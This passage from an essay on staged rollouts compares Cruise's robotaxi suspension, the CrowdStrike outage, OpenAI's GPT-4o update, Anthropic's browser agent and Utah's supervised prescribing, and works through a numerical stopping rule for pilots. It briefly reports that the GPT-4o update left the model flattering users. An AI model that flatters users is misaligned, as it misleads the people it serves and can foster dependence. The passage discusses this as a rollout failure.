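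On the night of 2 October, a driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

A longer pilot would probably not have revealed this fault. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct it and estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ruling out a fault that rare would take 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash, and Cruise had driven only about 5 million driverless miles. But Cruise's high crash rate in the city had already been a more general warning.

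The DMV suspended the permits on 24 October, citing safety and saying that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video of the first impact but not the dragging, which the officials learned about from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise soon stopped driverless trips nationwide. Its owner, General Motors, ended funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

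The DMV was able to stop the cars three weeks after the injury because it could still withdraw each permission it had given. But it depended on Cruise for the facts, which delayed its decision.

### An update with no stages

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors business computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a configuration file to its customers' Windows machines. The file made the software look for a 21st value in a list that had only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already failed, according to Microsoft.

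No AI model caused the CrowdStrike outage, but AI companies update their systems in the same way. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages and let customers stay a version behind. But it treated configuration files as minor and sent them to all customers at once after an automatic check. A fault in that check let the bad file through. OpenAI likewise expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle and did not announce it.

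CrowdStrike's faulty file was the easiest kind of fault for a first stage to catch, because almost every machine that loaded it crashed. By the 3/r rule, a handful of machines would have been enough to reveal the problem. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

After CrowdStrike withdrew the file, many computers still could not start normally, and technicians had to delete it from them one by one. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that large American companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion. The stranded passengers were bystanders, and most had probably never heard of CrowdStrike. The company now sends these files out in stages and lets customers decide when to take them.

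### What separated the better rollouts

| Rollout | Rule for the next step | Who could stop it | Time between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser agent | Lower attack rate, no figure | Anthropic | Three months, then nine |
| GPT-4o update | Good tests and user ratings | OpenAI | About a day |
| Project Glasswing | Stronger safeguards, no figure | Anthropic | Eight weeks, then months |
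| Utah prescribing | 100 patients, then 500 | Physicians at first, and the state | Depends on demand |
| Cruise | A new permit for each step | Two state agencies | 14 months from limited to citywide service |
| CrowdStrike update | An automatic check | CrowdStrike | None |

The evidence here is strongest for leaving time to make repairs. Anthropic had months to strengthen its browser agent before each expansion, and attacks on it succeeded much less often. OpenAI and CrowdStrike each left too little time even to notice the fault. In Glasswing, volunteers outside the company had to make the repairs, so the months between stages were not enough.

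None of the completed rollouts had a numerical stopping rule, so the case for one rests more on reasoning than on results. Suppose a maker would accept one serious failure in 100,000 sessions but not one in 5,000. Before a pilot of 30,000 sessions, it commits to stopping if there are two or more serious failures. A system with the acceptable failure rate would average 0.3 failures in the pilot, and the rule would stop it by chance about 4 percent of the time. A system with the unacceptable rate would average six, and the rule would stop it 98 percent of the time. The rule would stop a system that fails once in 10,000 sessions about 80 percent of the time.

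The maker has to choose the limit before it sees the results. Otherwise, as with GPT-4o, it can find a reason to trust the more encouraging evidence. The rule also has to cover repeated trials. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 sessions has a 5 percent chance of completing a 30,000-session pilot without a failure. If the maker ran that pilot ten times without repairing anything, it would have a 40 percent chance of getting at least one failure-free result to show a regulator.

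Utah's numerical thresholds for loosening supervision count patients rather than errors. Unless the state also sets a limit on errors, supervision could loosen while the physicians are still finding them.

An outsider with the power to stop a rollout matters most when the harm falls on people other than the users. OpenAI reversed its update within days, without an order from a regulator, because the people affected were its own customers and they complained at once. Pedestrians can't put the same pressure on a company by cancelling an account. Cruise had a commercial reason to play down one pedestrian's injury, and the DMV took its cars off San Francisco's streets. The DMV also banned Waymo from freeways before any injury in a closed lane had been reported.

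Staged rollouts also delay updates, which matters most when the update is itself a repair. CrowdStrike sent its files to everyone at once because attackers move quickly, and a customer who waits a week for protection may be attacked in the meantime. But the wait need only be as long as the likely faults take to appear. A crash appears within minutes, so an hour is enough for a configuration file. OpenAI needed a weekend of complaints to recognise that its model was flattering users, and a harm such as emotional dependence may take months to detect, by which time the company will probably have replaced the model.
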